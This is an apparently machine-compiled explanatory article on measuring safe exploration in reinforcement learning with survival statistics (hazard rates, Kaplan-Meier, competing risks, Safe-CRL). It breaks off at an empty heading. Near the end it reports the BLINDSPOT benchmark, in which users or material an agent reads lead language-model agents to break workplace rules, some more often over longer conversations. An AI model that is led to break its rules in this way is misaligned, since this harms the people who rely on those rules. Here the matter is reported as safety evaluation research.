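# Measuring safe exploration in reinforcement learning over long horizons

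## What safe exploration is and what a measurement of it must state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a real one. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state, or current situation, and picks an available action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward it receives over time.

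Much of this training is divided into episodes. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a start state until failure, completion or a time limit. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. A reset then puts the environment back in a start state, while the agent keeps what it has learned. A reset takes almost no effort in a simulator, but with a physical robot it can mean that somebody has to pick the machine up or replace it.

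An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest might never discover a better one, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal on present information but teach the agent about its environment. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows. This method doesn't account for what the random action might do. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". More sophisticated methods follow one exploratory plan over many steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that these could do more harm, because a bad plan pursued consistently is more insidious than random actions.

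Exploration can injure people when an agent learns in the physical world, whereas the worst result in an Atari game is a lost score. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announces a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that begins training by flailing at random while people work nearby. A factory can put a barrier around the arm, but this isn't possible for a car learning on public roads.

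### Defining it

Safe exploration means keeping harm within acceptable limits while the agent is still learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it similarly, as minimising the harm or undesirable behaviour that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Researchers agree on little beyond this rough definition. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) urges researchers to define what they are trying to achieve.

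The same run can count as safe under one definition of safe exploration and unsafe under another. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, describes several definitions. One requires that the agent never enter states that people have labeled unsafe. Another requires that it avoid outcomes that vary a lot, and a third that its total reward never drop as it learns. If knocking over a vase is labeled unsafe, a robot that knocks over the same vase in every episode and collects the same reward each time fails the first test but passes the other two. A fourth definition requires that the agent never enter a state it cannot come back from. The paper rejects this as a general standard because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, including gluing two parts together when that is the robot's job.

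Average reward is no substitute for any of these. García and Fernández give a small example with two policies. Ignoring a small term common to both, one policy earns 311 on average but 44 in its worst case, and the other earns 310 in both. An ordinary learning algorithm selects the first because its average is one point higher, even if the 44 represents a crash that barely affects the average.

The most important distinction for measurement is between harm the agent can recover from and harm it cannot. A robot that brushes against a vase can carry on, and the environment can record the contact as a cost, which is a number given to an unsafe step and kept separate from the reward. A failure is a harmful event that ends the run and that the agent cannot undo. A helicopter that hits the ground has failed. A vehicle stuck in soft sand has also failed, even if it still works, since *Concrete Problems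 in AI Safety* counts getting trapped as a danger, along with destruction.

Where that line falls depends on what can still happen next. A quadcopter diving from a great height is fine if it can pull out in time. The same dive started lower down is already lost, though nothing has broken yet. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, make this exact with what they call a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

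- every state in the zone satisfies the safety limits;
- every action in the zone leads only to states where the zone still offers an action to take, whichever of the outcomes that the agent's model allows turns out to be true.

An agent inside such a zone can stay safe indefinitely, provided the true outcome is among those its model allows. An agent that has left the largest zone possible in the real environment may have done no damage yet but have no way left to avoid a crash. If the run ends one step before the crash, a measurement that counts only visible damage will record it as safe. Yang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the interaction, once started, cannot stop until the agent has finished the task.

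### Safe while learning, or safe at the end

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning to earn high reward in problems where safety matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Under this definition, a developer who calls a system safe may mean only that the finished policy is safe, even if training destroyed many robots, or may mean that training was safe too. Safe exploration is about safety during training, which Yang and colleagues express as a requirement that every intermediate policy be safe as well as the last one.

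*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) shows that testing only the finished policy can miss failures that happened during training. In one experiment, a robot has to cross a small island to reach a goal. It is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. The researchers trained Rainbow and A2C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms (algorithms that use neural networks), for a million steps per run. Both solved the task, but both also stepped into the water more than 100 times during training, even after the researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce noise.

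The importance of the training-time number depends on where training happens. Yang and colleagues contrast an agent that learns offline, from a simulator or stored data, and is deployed afterwards with one that learns while working in the real world. A simulated agent can drown a hundred times without harming anyone. Counting those drownings is still useful as practice for tasks that no simulator captures well enough, but the count then represents harm that did not occur.

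Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the difference between performance and safety into a formula. Let πₙ be the policy the agent uses in episode n and π* the best policy that respects the safety limit. J_r is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less, and J_c is the cost it can expect on the same terms. The agent's regret over N episodes is then

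R(N) = Σₙ [ J_r(π*) − J_r(πₙ) ], subject to J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every n from 1 to N,

where d is the cost budget. Poor performance goes into a sum, so an agent may do badly at first and still end with an acceptable total. The safety condition has to hold in each episode separately, and a blameless fiftieth episode does nothing to excuse the third. It is a condition on expected cost, though, so a single unlucky episode can exceed d without breaking it.

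### A dispute over accidents

Exploration also happens on two timescales. Across episodes, the training algorithm sends the agent to different parts of the environment so that later episodes go better. ε-greedy does this using a rule that a human wrote. Within an episode, the policy gathers the information it needs for the current task. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, so its robots have to use their sensors to locate them. If a robot hits a wall, the cause is across-episode exploration if ε-greedy picked a random turn, and within-episode exploration if the robot was edging round a corner to see what was there.

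Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have used this distinction to criticise the usual meaning of safe exploration in machine learning, which is that the agent makes no accidental mistakes. They object that it is unclear by whose standard a mistake is accidental. To an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident, so the definition covers most of AI safety. To the agent, an accident is something it did not intend, which makes sense only if the agent has fairly coherent intentions, and even then avoiding such accidents is ordinary competence. By the standard of the training objective, every failure to generalise is an accident. The critics would rather define safe exploration as better exploration across episodes, so that gathering data for later does less damage to the current episode.

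Defenders of the usual definition reply that the engineer's view suits present systems. A company that trains a self-driving car wants no collisions, and its engineers can use what they know about roads to steer the training away from them. The defenders asked for a situation that counts under only one of the two definitions, and the critics did not produce one. The defenders conceded that the engineer's definition is a poor fit for much more powerful systems.

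Some of the discussion did not follow the split between the two camps. One contributor to Safety Gym expected the boundaries between episodes to gradually disappear, since people learn without them. The same contributor expected "accident" to become a matter of degree, ranging from a robot arm crashing into a table, which is plainly an accident, to a motion that wears out its joints a little faster, which is merely something to avoid. The critics answered that even without episodes, it would still matter whether the training process rewards a given piece of exploration or imposes it from outside. The discussion also included a proposal to drop the special vocabulary and design for low regret, on the grounds that a low-regret learner has to avoid catastrophes if they are bad enough to dominate total regret.

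The defenders have the stronger case on measurement, provided the engineer names the harmful events before the run starts. The measurement then doesn't depend on whether an event counts as an "accident", and Safety Gym's practice of summing costs over all of training suits either definition. The critics' distinction is still useful for diagnosis, because lowering ε removes crashes caused by random actions but not crashes the policy produces by itself.

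### What a figure has to come with

"More than 100 entries into the water" means little unless the reader knows five things about the island experiment. The same five apply to any safety figure.

1. Which event counts. On the island it is stepping on a water tile, which destroys the robot. By default, Safety Gym scores a 1 for any unsafe interaction, such as touching a fragile object, and a 0 otherwise. A hundred of those could be a hundred scratches.
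2. Over how many steps. The island runs lasted a million steps each. A hundred losses in the first thousand would describe a much worse agent.
3. During training or after it. These losses happened during training, and behaviour changed a great deal along the way: Rainbow began with entirely random actions and ended with about 1% random ones. A figure for the whole of training blends the two.
4. With or without resets. A robot that breaks on contact with water can enter it a hundred times only because the simulator supplies a new robot each time. Without resets the experiment would have ended at the first splash.
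5. What the agent knew beforehand, or could sense in time. The island robot received its distance from the nearest water at every step, but neither algorithm had any means of using it as a safety limit. The result is therefore about agents that ignored a warning, and it leaves open how they would deal with a danger nobody had warned them of.

The last item is easy to leave out, but it can change the meaning of all the others. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues define exploration risk as a set of outcomes that are both undesirable and unfamiliar, meaning that the outcome's value is below one threshold and the agent's confidence in its knowledge of the state and action is below another. Of the kinds of risk they distinguish, only this one changes as the agent learns. A hole in the ground is an exploration risk to an agent that has never encountered one, but an agent that knows where the hole is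 can walk around it if the ground is not slippery. Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration almost impossible for an agent with no prior model, since it could learn what is unsafe only by doing something unsafe. Two agents that fall the same number of times may therefore have faced very different tasks, depending on what they knew at the start.

The set-up also includes any people who are ready to intervene. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* discusses two self-driving vehicle accidents in which the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding of probable cause centred on the lack of adequate safety measures. If a driver can take over, a collision count measures the car and the driver together, and anyone reporting the count should state this.

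### Four rovers

An invented example will make it easier to compare measures later. It has four rovers and a map with 400 safe cells and some pits. A rover that drives into a pit is lost, and its episode ends. Each rover can take eight actions. Four move it, one in each direction, and the other four operate instruments without moving it. Each rover runs 100 episodes of at most 1,000 steps and starts every episode intact.

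The rovers' behavior does not change from one episode to the next, so each rover has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the probability that an agent fails at a given step if it has not failed earlier.

| Rover | Behaviour | Hazard rate per step | Safe cells visited over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Repeats one instrument action in one cell | 0 | 1 |
| Loop | Circles the same safe cells, using the four moves equally | 0 | 12 |
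| Careful | Makes each move 20% of the time and uses each instrument 5% of the time | 0.00005 | 300 |
| Random | Uses all eight actions equally | 0.001 | 180 |

Idle and Loop never fall into a pit, but neither is suited to surveying a planet. Careful and Random sometimes fall. The set-up deliberately does not specify whether a rover can recognise a pit before driving into it.

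## Survival rate, survival curve and hazard rate

The survival rate is the share of runs with no failure up to a stated step. If 100 rovers set out and 37 are still working after 1,000 steps, the survival rate at step 1,000 is 0.37. The rate has to be reported with its step, because the same rovers could have had a survival rate of 0.90 at step 100.

Computing the rate at every step gives the survival curve. Let T be the step at which a run fails. The curve is

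S(t) = P(T > t),

the probability of no failure up to step t. It starts at 1 and never rises. In the same notation, the hazard rate from the table of rovers is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

Anyone who has one of these can calculate the other. To get through three steps, an agent has to survive step 1, then step 2, then step 3, and each time its chance of doing so is 1 minus the hazard rate. Multiplying the chances gives

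S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

In the other direction, h(t) = 1 − S(t)/S(t − 1), which is the fraction of the remaining runs that fail at step t.

The four rovers have constant hazard rates, so the product is a power. Careful's survival rate at step 1,000 is 0.99995 to the power 1,000, or 0.951. Random's is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 0.368. Over 100 episodes, that means losing about 5 Careful rovers and 63 Random ones. A constant hazard is also memoryless, as Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. A Random rover that has survived 900 steps is as likely to fall in the next 100 as one that has just set out.

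Most real hazards depend on the agent's state and action. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022), a study of intensive-care treatment, gives each pair of patient state and treatment its own hazard rate. To calculate the survival probability, it is then necessary to multiply the chances of surviving each step along every course the illness might take, and average the results.

The survival rate of a mixed group is the average of its members' survival rates, and averaging their hazard rates first gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the rovers are Careful and half are Random. Their average hazard rate at the start is 0.000525, which would give a survival rate of 0.59 over 1,000 steps. The true figure is 0.66, the average of 0.951 for Careful rovers and 0.368 for Random ones. Random rovers tend to fall sooner, so Careful rovers make up a growing share of the survivors. The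 group's hazard rate therefore drops to about 0.0003 by step 1,000, although no rover has become more careful. The same caution applies to any curve pooled over different agents or tasks, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a version of this result for AI agents' success curves.

### When two curves cross

Two more hypothetical rovers, Early and Steady, face different risks. Early lands among pits and has a hazard rate of 0.002 at each of its first 100 steps, then reaches flat ground, where its hazard rate is zero. Steady works on terrain with sparse pits throughout, and its hazard rate is 0.0005 at every step.

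| Step | Survival rate, Early | Survival rate, Steady |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

A team that tests both for 200 steps will choose Steady. If the mission then lasts 1,000 steps, the team can expect to lose 39 rovers in 100, when Early would have cost it 18. A longer test doesn't settle the matter either, since the rate at step 1,000 would mislead a team whose mission lasts 150 steps. The remedy is to publish the whole curve, or at least the rate at several steps. (Projecting a curve beyond the last observed step is a separate problem.)

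Such curves also cross in data from real robots. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four control policies on a robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Its curves show time to success instead of time to failure, but the arithmetic is the same. A policy called ACT had the third-best average time per item, at 101 seconds against 77 and 78 for the top two, but the best chance of beating a human operator's time, at 13% against about 10% for each of those two. ACT had more very quick successes but did worse later on, so its curve crossed theirs.

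### Runs that stop before anything happens

Suppose a team makes ten runs with a limit of 1,000 steps. One run fails at step 200. An operator stops another at step 300 because the test hall is closing. A third fails at step 400, and the other seven reach the limit without failing.

Statisticians call the run that stopped at step 300 censored because its survival time is known only to exceed 300 steps. The seven runs that reached the limit are also censored, at step 1,000, but this matters only for estimates beyond that step.

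The obvious way to get a survival rate is to count every run that didn't fail, which gives 8 out of 10, or 0.80. This credits the stopped run with 700 steps it never took. Leaving that run out gives 7 out of 9, or 0.78, and wastes the 300 steps it did survive. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses those steps and assumes nothing about any particular fate afterwards. Its formula is

S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all failure steps up to t,

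where dⱼ is the number of runs that fail at the j-th failure step and nⱼ the number still under observation just before it. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for medical researchers, explains that each patient contributes for as long as they are known to be free of the event. For the ten runs, the calculation goes like this:

1. Before step 200 nothing has failed, and the estimate is 1.
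2. At step 200 one of ten runs fails. The estimate falls to 9/10, or 0.90.
3. At step 300 the operator stops a run. Nothing has failed, so the estimate stays at 0.90, but the number of runs under observation drops from nine to eight.
4. At step 400 one of those eight fails. The estimate becomes 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.7875.
5. Nothing else fails, so the estimate at the limit is 0.79.

Seven of the eight runs that continued past step 300 survived to the end, so the stopped run counts as seven-eighths of a survivor. This lowers the estimate by only 0.01, but if the operator had stopped five runs at step 300, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 0.90 × 3/4, or 0.68, while the naive figure would still be 0.80. With only ten runs, the standard error of the 0.79 estimate is about 0.13, much larger than the 0.01 correction.

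The method assumes that the reason a run stops is unrelated to the danger, and robot tests often break this assumption. Stopping a run because the hall is closing is fine. But if the operator hit the stop button because the robot was sliding towards a pit, the run was probably about to fail, and treating it as typical makes the agent look safer than it is. Counting it as a failure would give 0.70. Anyone who tests with a person standing by should record why each run stopped.

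### Average steps survived

A survival curve is awkward to put in a results table, so researchers often reduce it to the restricted mean survival time. This is the area under the curve up to a limit τ, or in steps

RMST(τ) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1).

The restricted mean survival time is the average number of steps an agent survives before it fails or reaches the step limit. The limit is necessary because a run that never fails has no failure time to average.

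With a constant hazard rate h, the sum is (1 − (1 − h)^τ)/h. At a limit of 1,000 steps, it is about 975 steps for Careful and 632 for Random, while Idle and Loop get the full 1,000. For the ten test runs, the area is 200 × 1 + 200 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.7875, or 852.5 steps. The plain average of the run lengths is only 790 because it counts the stopped run as a failure at step 300.

The limit compresses differences in mean survival time between agents. Random survives about two-thirds as many steps as Careful on average, but it has 20 times the hazard rate and loses 13 times as many rovers. Rankings also still depend on the limit. With a limit of 600 steps, Early has the higher survival rate at the end (0.82 against 0.74), but Steady has the higher mean (518 steps against 500) because Early loses rovers sooner.

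A late failure can be better than an early one, depending on the harm. A rover that falls at step 900 has already sent back 900 steps of data. But a bystander hit at step 900 is hurt just as badly as one hit at step 1, so for that kind of harm the survival rate at the end of the job is the less misleading measure.

### Safe-CRL: what happens when training ignores survival

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found that contrastive reinforcement learning, a successful method of training robots, discards information about survival, and that restoring it makes a large difference. The method trains a robot to reach whatever goal position it is given. The algorithm takes a state and action from a stored run, jumps forward a random number of steps in the same run, and treats the position there as a goal that the action led to. One neural network, the critic, learns to score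 these pairs of action and goal above mismatched pairs. Another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

A problem arises when a fall ends the run, because the algorithm can pick only future states that were recorded, and these all come before the fall. Suppose one action takes the robot to its goal, where it stands for 500 steps, and another takes it to the same goal, where it falls after ten steps. Both actions supply examples of success at full weight, so the critic learns to score them alike.

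Li and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Early in training most runs are short, so the robot may learn mainly from runs that were about to fail and keep producing more of them. The robot may also learn to lunge at the goal and fall over on arrival.

The missing quantity is what they call the survival mass. The length of the jump, H, follows a geometric distribution with discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the experiments, so a jump averages 100 steps. For a state-action pair x, the survival mass is the probability that the jump lands before the failure:

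Z(x) = Σₕ (1 − γ)γ^(h−1) × P(failure comes after step h | x).

The last factor is a survival curve measured from x, so Z is a weighted average of that curve in which the steps soonest after x count most. For a single run with L steps left before failure, Z is 1 − γ^L, which is 0.993 for the robot that stood for 500 steps and 0.096 for the one that fell after ten. The ordinary method in effect divides each run by Z, which scales up the short run about tenfold and leaves the long one almost unchanged.

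Safe-CRL, the corrected method, makes two changes. It multiplies each of the critic's training examples by 1 − γ^L, which cancels the inflation. It also trains a small extra network to predict Z and adds log Z to the score that the actor is trained to maximise. The log Z term has a coefficient of exactly 1 because the true value of an action is Z multiplied by the quantity the critic can learn. Safe-CRL needs one bit recording whether a run ended in failure, but no cost signal or human labels.

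The survival mass works as a training signal but would make a poor safety score. It is 0.995 for Careful and 0.909 for Random, a much smaller gap than the one between their survival rates at step 1,000, because it gives little weight to steps beyond the next few hundred.

The experiments covered 12 simulated tasks. Two were navigation tasks with simple wheeled or sliding robots, which failed by entering an obstacle, a pitfall or the path of a moving object. In the other ten, a four-legged Ant or a two-legged Humanoid failed by falling. In four of those ten, the robot could also fail by entering a pitfall. Li and colleagues made the floor slippery and weakened the Humanoid's joints to provoke more falls. The baseline was Scaling-CRL, the same method without the corrections, trained on the same modified robots. Runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over 128 parallel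 evaluation environments and five repeats of training.

They reported three measures. Survival time is the number of steps before failure or the limit, and its average is the restricted mean survival time at 1,000 steps. Time at goal is the number of steps spent inside the goal region. Goal coverage is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at least once. Each cell gives the baseline result, followed by the Safe-CRL result.

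| Task | Survival time | Time at goal | Goal coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 555 → 632 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| Car Goal | 465 → 550 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 74.2 → 79.7 |
| Ant Goal | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87.2 → 81.0 |
| Ant H-Maze | 587 → 796 | 391 → 413 | 58.3 → 54.0 |
| Ant Cross Maze | 426 → 785 | 216 → 314 | 56.1 → 46.0 |
| Ant Big Maze | 300 → 768 | 122 → 371 | 62.4 → 51.8 |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 295 → 821 | 117 → 452 | 72.9 → 62.7 |
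| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 491 → 847 | 109 → 348 | 41.8 → 51.3 |
| Humanoid Goal | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 60.9 → 78.5 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 130 → 374 | 0.6 → 200 | 5.6 → 31.9 |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 121 → 638 | 14 → 493 | 53.7 → 68.0 |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 30.8 → 66.7 |

Survival time and time at goal rose in every task, though time at goal is tiny in the first two because the goal moves as soon as the robot reaches it. Goal coverage rose in seven tasks and fell in five, all of them Ant tasks, by as much as ten or eleven percentage points. Li and colleagues respond that time at goal rose in those five as well, so the robots did not survive longer by giving up on their goals. This is a fair point, but in Ant H-Maze the gain of 22 steps is smaller than the spread between repeats of the baseline. The old policy would still be more useful in those mazes for a delivery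 robot that only has to arrive once, provided that falls were acceptable.

The means also give only a minimum for how often the robots still fail. Episodes can last at most 1,000 steps, and the Humanoid Goal average after the correction is 386, so at most 38.6% of episodes can have reached the limit and at least 61% ended in a fall. In Ant Goal, the same reasoning gives a minimum failure rate of 9%, down from 58% before the correction. Finding the actual rates would require the survival curves.

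Most of the improvement came from the change to the actor. In a smaller experiment on Humanoid Goal, with shallower networks, the baseline survived 114 steps on average. Only reweighting the critic's examples raised this to 146, only adding log Z to the actor raised it to 397, and doing both raised it to 413.

All these figures describe how a trained policy behaves in evaluation. They don't count falls during training, which Safe-CRL needs because they are its only source of safety information. The paper provides good evidence about how to learn from failures in a simulator, but none that a robot could learn this way without breaking.

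Safe-CRL makes the same mistake as the naive figure of 8 out of 10. To train the network that predicts Z, the algorithm draws a jump length and records whether the run failed within it. Some jumps go past the time limit, so their outcome is unknown, but the algorithm labels them as survived. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can overestimate the survival mass.

The size of the error depends on the time limit. In a run that lasts all 1,000 steps, about one label in ten rests on this assumption on average, mostly for states that the robot reaches late, such as standing at the goal. Even with a hazard rate of 0.001, only about 9% of those labels would be wrong, so the bias is probably small. But with a limit of 100 steps, 63% of the labels in a full-length run would rest on the assumption, and a robot that always fell at step 150 would look perfectly safe.

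*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to handle runs that end without the event. It trains a network to predict the hazard rate at each step and counts such runs only for their observed steps. The event in this paper is reaching the goal, so a longer survival time is worse. Li and colleagues leave a correction of this kind to future work.

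### Survival curves for language-model agents

The same statistics work for events other than physical damage. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a language-model agent could either claim a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait. Agents that waited to the end received 2. The event is the first claim, and runs with no claim are censored at the end.

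The researchers ran eight models from 2024 and 2025 a total of 84,540 times under 64 combinations of conditions. They told agents to play a child, an adult or a senior, or specified no age, and gave them a craving for sweets, a milder liking, a neutral attitude or no stated attitude. Some agents could see what others had done. Some had to question themselves before acting, while for others this was optional.

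Roughly one run in six ended in a claim, and about 6% of agents claimed at the first opportunity. The models differed in when they claimed, which a single completion rate would not show. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard rate throughout, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had most of its risk in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and another in the last six steps.

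To separate the effects of the conditions, the study used a hazard regression:

log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x marks whether a condition applied to the run, each β measures that condition's effect, and αₜ lets the underlying risk differ from step to step. Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio, the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of claiming at each step. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds by 8.65, which would raise a hazard rate of 1% to about 8%. Playing a senior multiplied them by 5.60, and compulsory self-questioning multiplied them by 1.10. Seeing other agents made no detectable difference.

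Such results may not carry over from one model to another. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion study by the same group with 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, found that isolating agents from each other cut the odds of a claim by 22%, while playing a child changed them by a factor of 66.

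Two summary figures in the eight-model study need careful interpretation. The study reports a restricted mean survival time of 16.47 steps, but if 82.4% of runs lasted 20 steps, those runs alone would contribute slightly more than that. The area under the survival curve must therefore stop before step 20, probably at step 19, the horizon in the companion study. The study also reports a median time to claim of about 17 steps, but a survival curve that ends at 0.82 never falls to one half, so it has no median within 20 steps. If the figure covers only the runs that ended in a claim, it leaves out the great majority that didn't. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which tracked how long language models stay consistent over eight rounds of adversarial questioning, handles this better by writing such medians as "7.8+".

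A claim in this task harms nobody. The agent loses one point, and its rules allow it to claim at any time. The study therefore measures how long an agent sticks to a plan under temptation, and its survival rates shouldn't be compared with survival rates for robots avoiding falls into pits. The same regression would work just as well with falls as the event and conditions such as floor friction and speed.

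### Success, failure and running out of time

So far we have considered only runs that fail or continue. In many tasks a run can also end in success, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count that run in the survival curve.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, a rover has to collect a sample. It succeeds at step 100 in 60 runs, falls into a pit at step 500 in 20, and is still searching at step 1,000 in the other 20. If successes count as survivors, the survival rate is 0.80. If each success is treated as a censored run, the Kaplan–Meier estimate falls to 0.50 at step 500, because 20 of the 40 runs still under observation fail at that step.

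The 0.80 is correct as the share of runs without a failure, but it is misleading as the chance of surviving 1,000 steps of work, because the 60 successful rovers did only 100 steps each. For a longer job, 0.80 could be far too high. The 0.50 estimates survival if the finished rovers had kept going and faced the same risk as those still searching. That assumption is doubtful if the searchers were in worse terrain, in which case 0.50 could be too low.

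Statisticians call endings that exclude each other competing risks. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) gives the standard definition of a cumulative incidence curve for each kind of ending k:

Fₖ(t) = P(the run has ended by step t, with ending k).

At any step, the incidence curves for success and failure add up to 1 minus the probability that the run is still going. At step 1,000, the sample-collecting rovers have an incidence of 0.60 for success and 0.20 for failure, with 0.20 still going. Calculating these three numbers requires no assumption about what finished rovers would have done next. The curves also show when runs ended, and all the failures came from rovers that had been out for a long time.

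Published work treats the time limit in at least three ways. Safe-CRL counts a run that reaches the limit as survived. Arkhangelskiy counts an unfinished item as censored, because the robot was still working at the time limit, but treats an item lost outside the bins as one that will never succeed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a robot that hasn't completed its task by the limit as having failed. A robot that stands still for the whole run would therefore count as a survivor under the first rule, a censored case under the second and a failure under the third.

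Ending a run at success can also hide a later failure. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues describe a humanoid that lunges at its target at high speed and falls on arrival. If the run ended on arrival, it would count as a success. Nanayakkara assigns a survival probability of 1 to patients on release from intensive care, and the patient data exclude people who died in hospital after that release. Nanayakkara also notes that survivors face readmission and a shorter life. A robot trial can avoid the problem by continuing the run for a fixed number of steps after the robot reaches the goal and recording any failure in that period.

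## What a survival record says about longer runs

A survival curve ends where the test ended, and most agents go on to work for much longer than that. Over the extra steps a small risk can grow into near-certain failure. The Careful rover has a hazard rate of 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 steps on average:

| Steps | Survival rate, Careful |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% |

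At first the chance of failure grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, so it is 5% over 1,000 steps and nearly twice that over 2,000. Over longer runs, half of all Careful rovers fail within about 13,900 steps, half of the rest fail in the next 13,900, and so on. For 95% of rovers to last 100,000 steps, the hazard rate would have to be about 100 times lower.

### Three premises

A team that had only ever run Careful for 1,000 steps could have got the 61% by raising 0.951 to the tenth power. That calculation depends on three premises:

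1. The hazard rate is constant within a run, so step 9,000 is no more dangerous than step 900.
2. The environments are similar. The test maps are as dangerous as one another, and as dangerous as the places where the agent will work.
3. The policy stays the same.

The four rovers satisfy all three because the example says so. With a real agent, the team has to check.

A simple check of the first premise is to compare the two halves of the test. If the hazard rate is constant, the share of runs that survive the first half should equal the share of those survivors that also survive the second. Estimating a separate hazard rate for each step, as Bogdanov and colleagues did in their marshmallow test, gives a finer check. One of their models took most of its risk in the first two or three steps, so a projection from those steps would have been far too pessimistic. Neither check can detect a change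 in the hazard rate that begins after the test ends.

### Mixed environments

Suppose rovers work on two kinds of map that look alike. Half the maps are dangerous, with a hazard rate of 0.001 per step, and half are mild, with a rate of 0.00001. After 1,000 steps, 37% of the rovers on dangerous maps and 99% of those on mild maps are still working, so the test gives a survival rate of 68%. Projecting this to 10,000 steps at a constant hazard rate gives 2%, but the true rate is 45%. By then almost every rover on a dangerous map has failed, while 90% of those on mild maps are still working.

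As in the mixed group of Careful and Random rovers, the pooled hazard rate falls because higher-risk rovers fail first. Here it drops from about 0.0005 at the start to nearly 0.00001 by step 10,000. Statisticians call this kind of hidden difference frailty, an unobserved multiplier that makes one unit's hazard rate higher than another's. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate may fall because each person becomes less likely to reoffend, or because there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, whose risks never change.

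The half-and-half check would catch the problem on the maps, where about 80% of rovers survive the first 500 steps and 85% of those survive the next 500. But a team can't determine from the check whether its maps differ or its rovers are getting better at avoiding pits. If the rovers have improved, the team can send a survivor to a new map with some confidence, but if the maps differ, the survivor's long record mostly shows that it was on a mild one.

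The 45% is also an average, and no single map has that survival rate. A rover's chance of lasting 10,000 steps is 90% on a mild map and practically zero on a dangerous one. At a site where nine maps in ten are dangerous, the survival rate at 10,000 steps would be 9%.

Something similar may be happening in tests of language-model agents. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in simulated workplaces and tests whether a user, or material the agent reads, can lead it to break a rule. When the test allowed only one turn of conversation, 5% of GPT-4o's runs ended in an unsafe outcome. At a constant hazard rate, that figure would rise to 19% at four turns and 34% at eight, but the observed figures were 11% and 17%, with 22% for full-length runs. Newer models ranged from 2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) at full length. Because the benchmark mixes 22 kinds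 of attack with 35 scenarios, we would expect the pooled hazard rate to fall even if no agent became more careful.

Yet the same paper also traced 16 unsafe runs turn by turn. None became unsafe in the first four turns, and only half had done so by turn 11, so the risk appears to rise during a run, though 16 runs is a small sample. Attackers may also act directly when they have only one turn and build up slowly when they have 15. If so, a one-turn run is a different test from the first turn of a long run, and a single hazard curve can't describe both.

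### When risk rises with time

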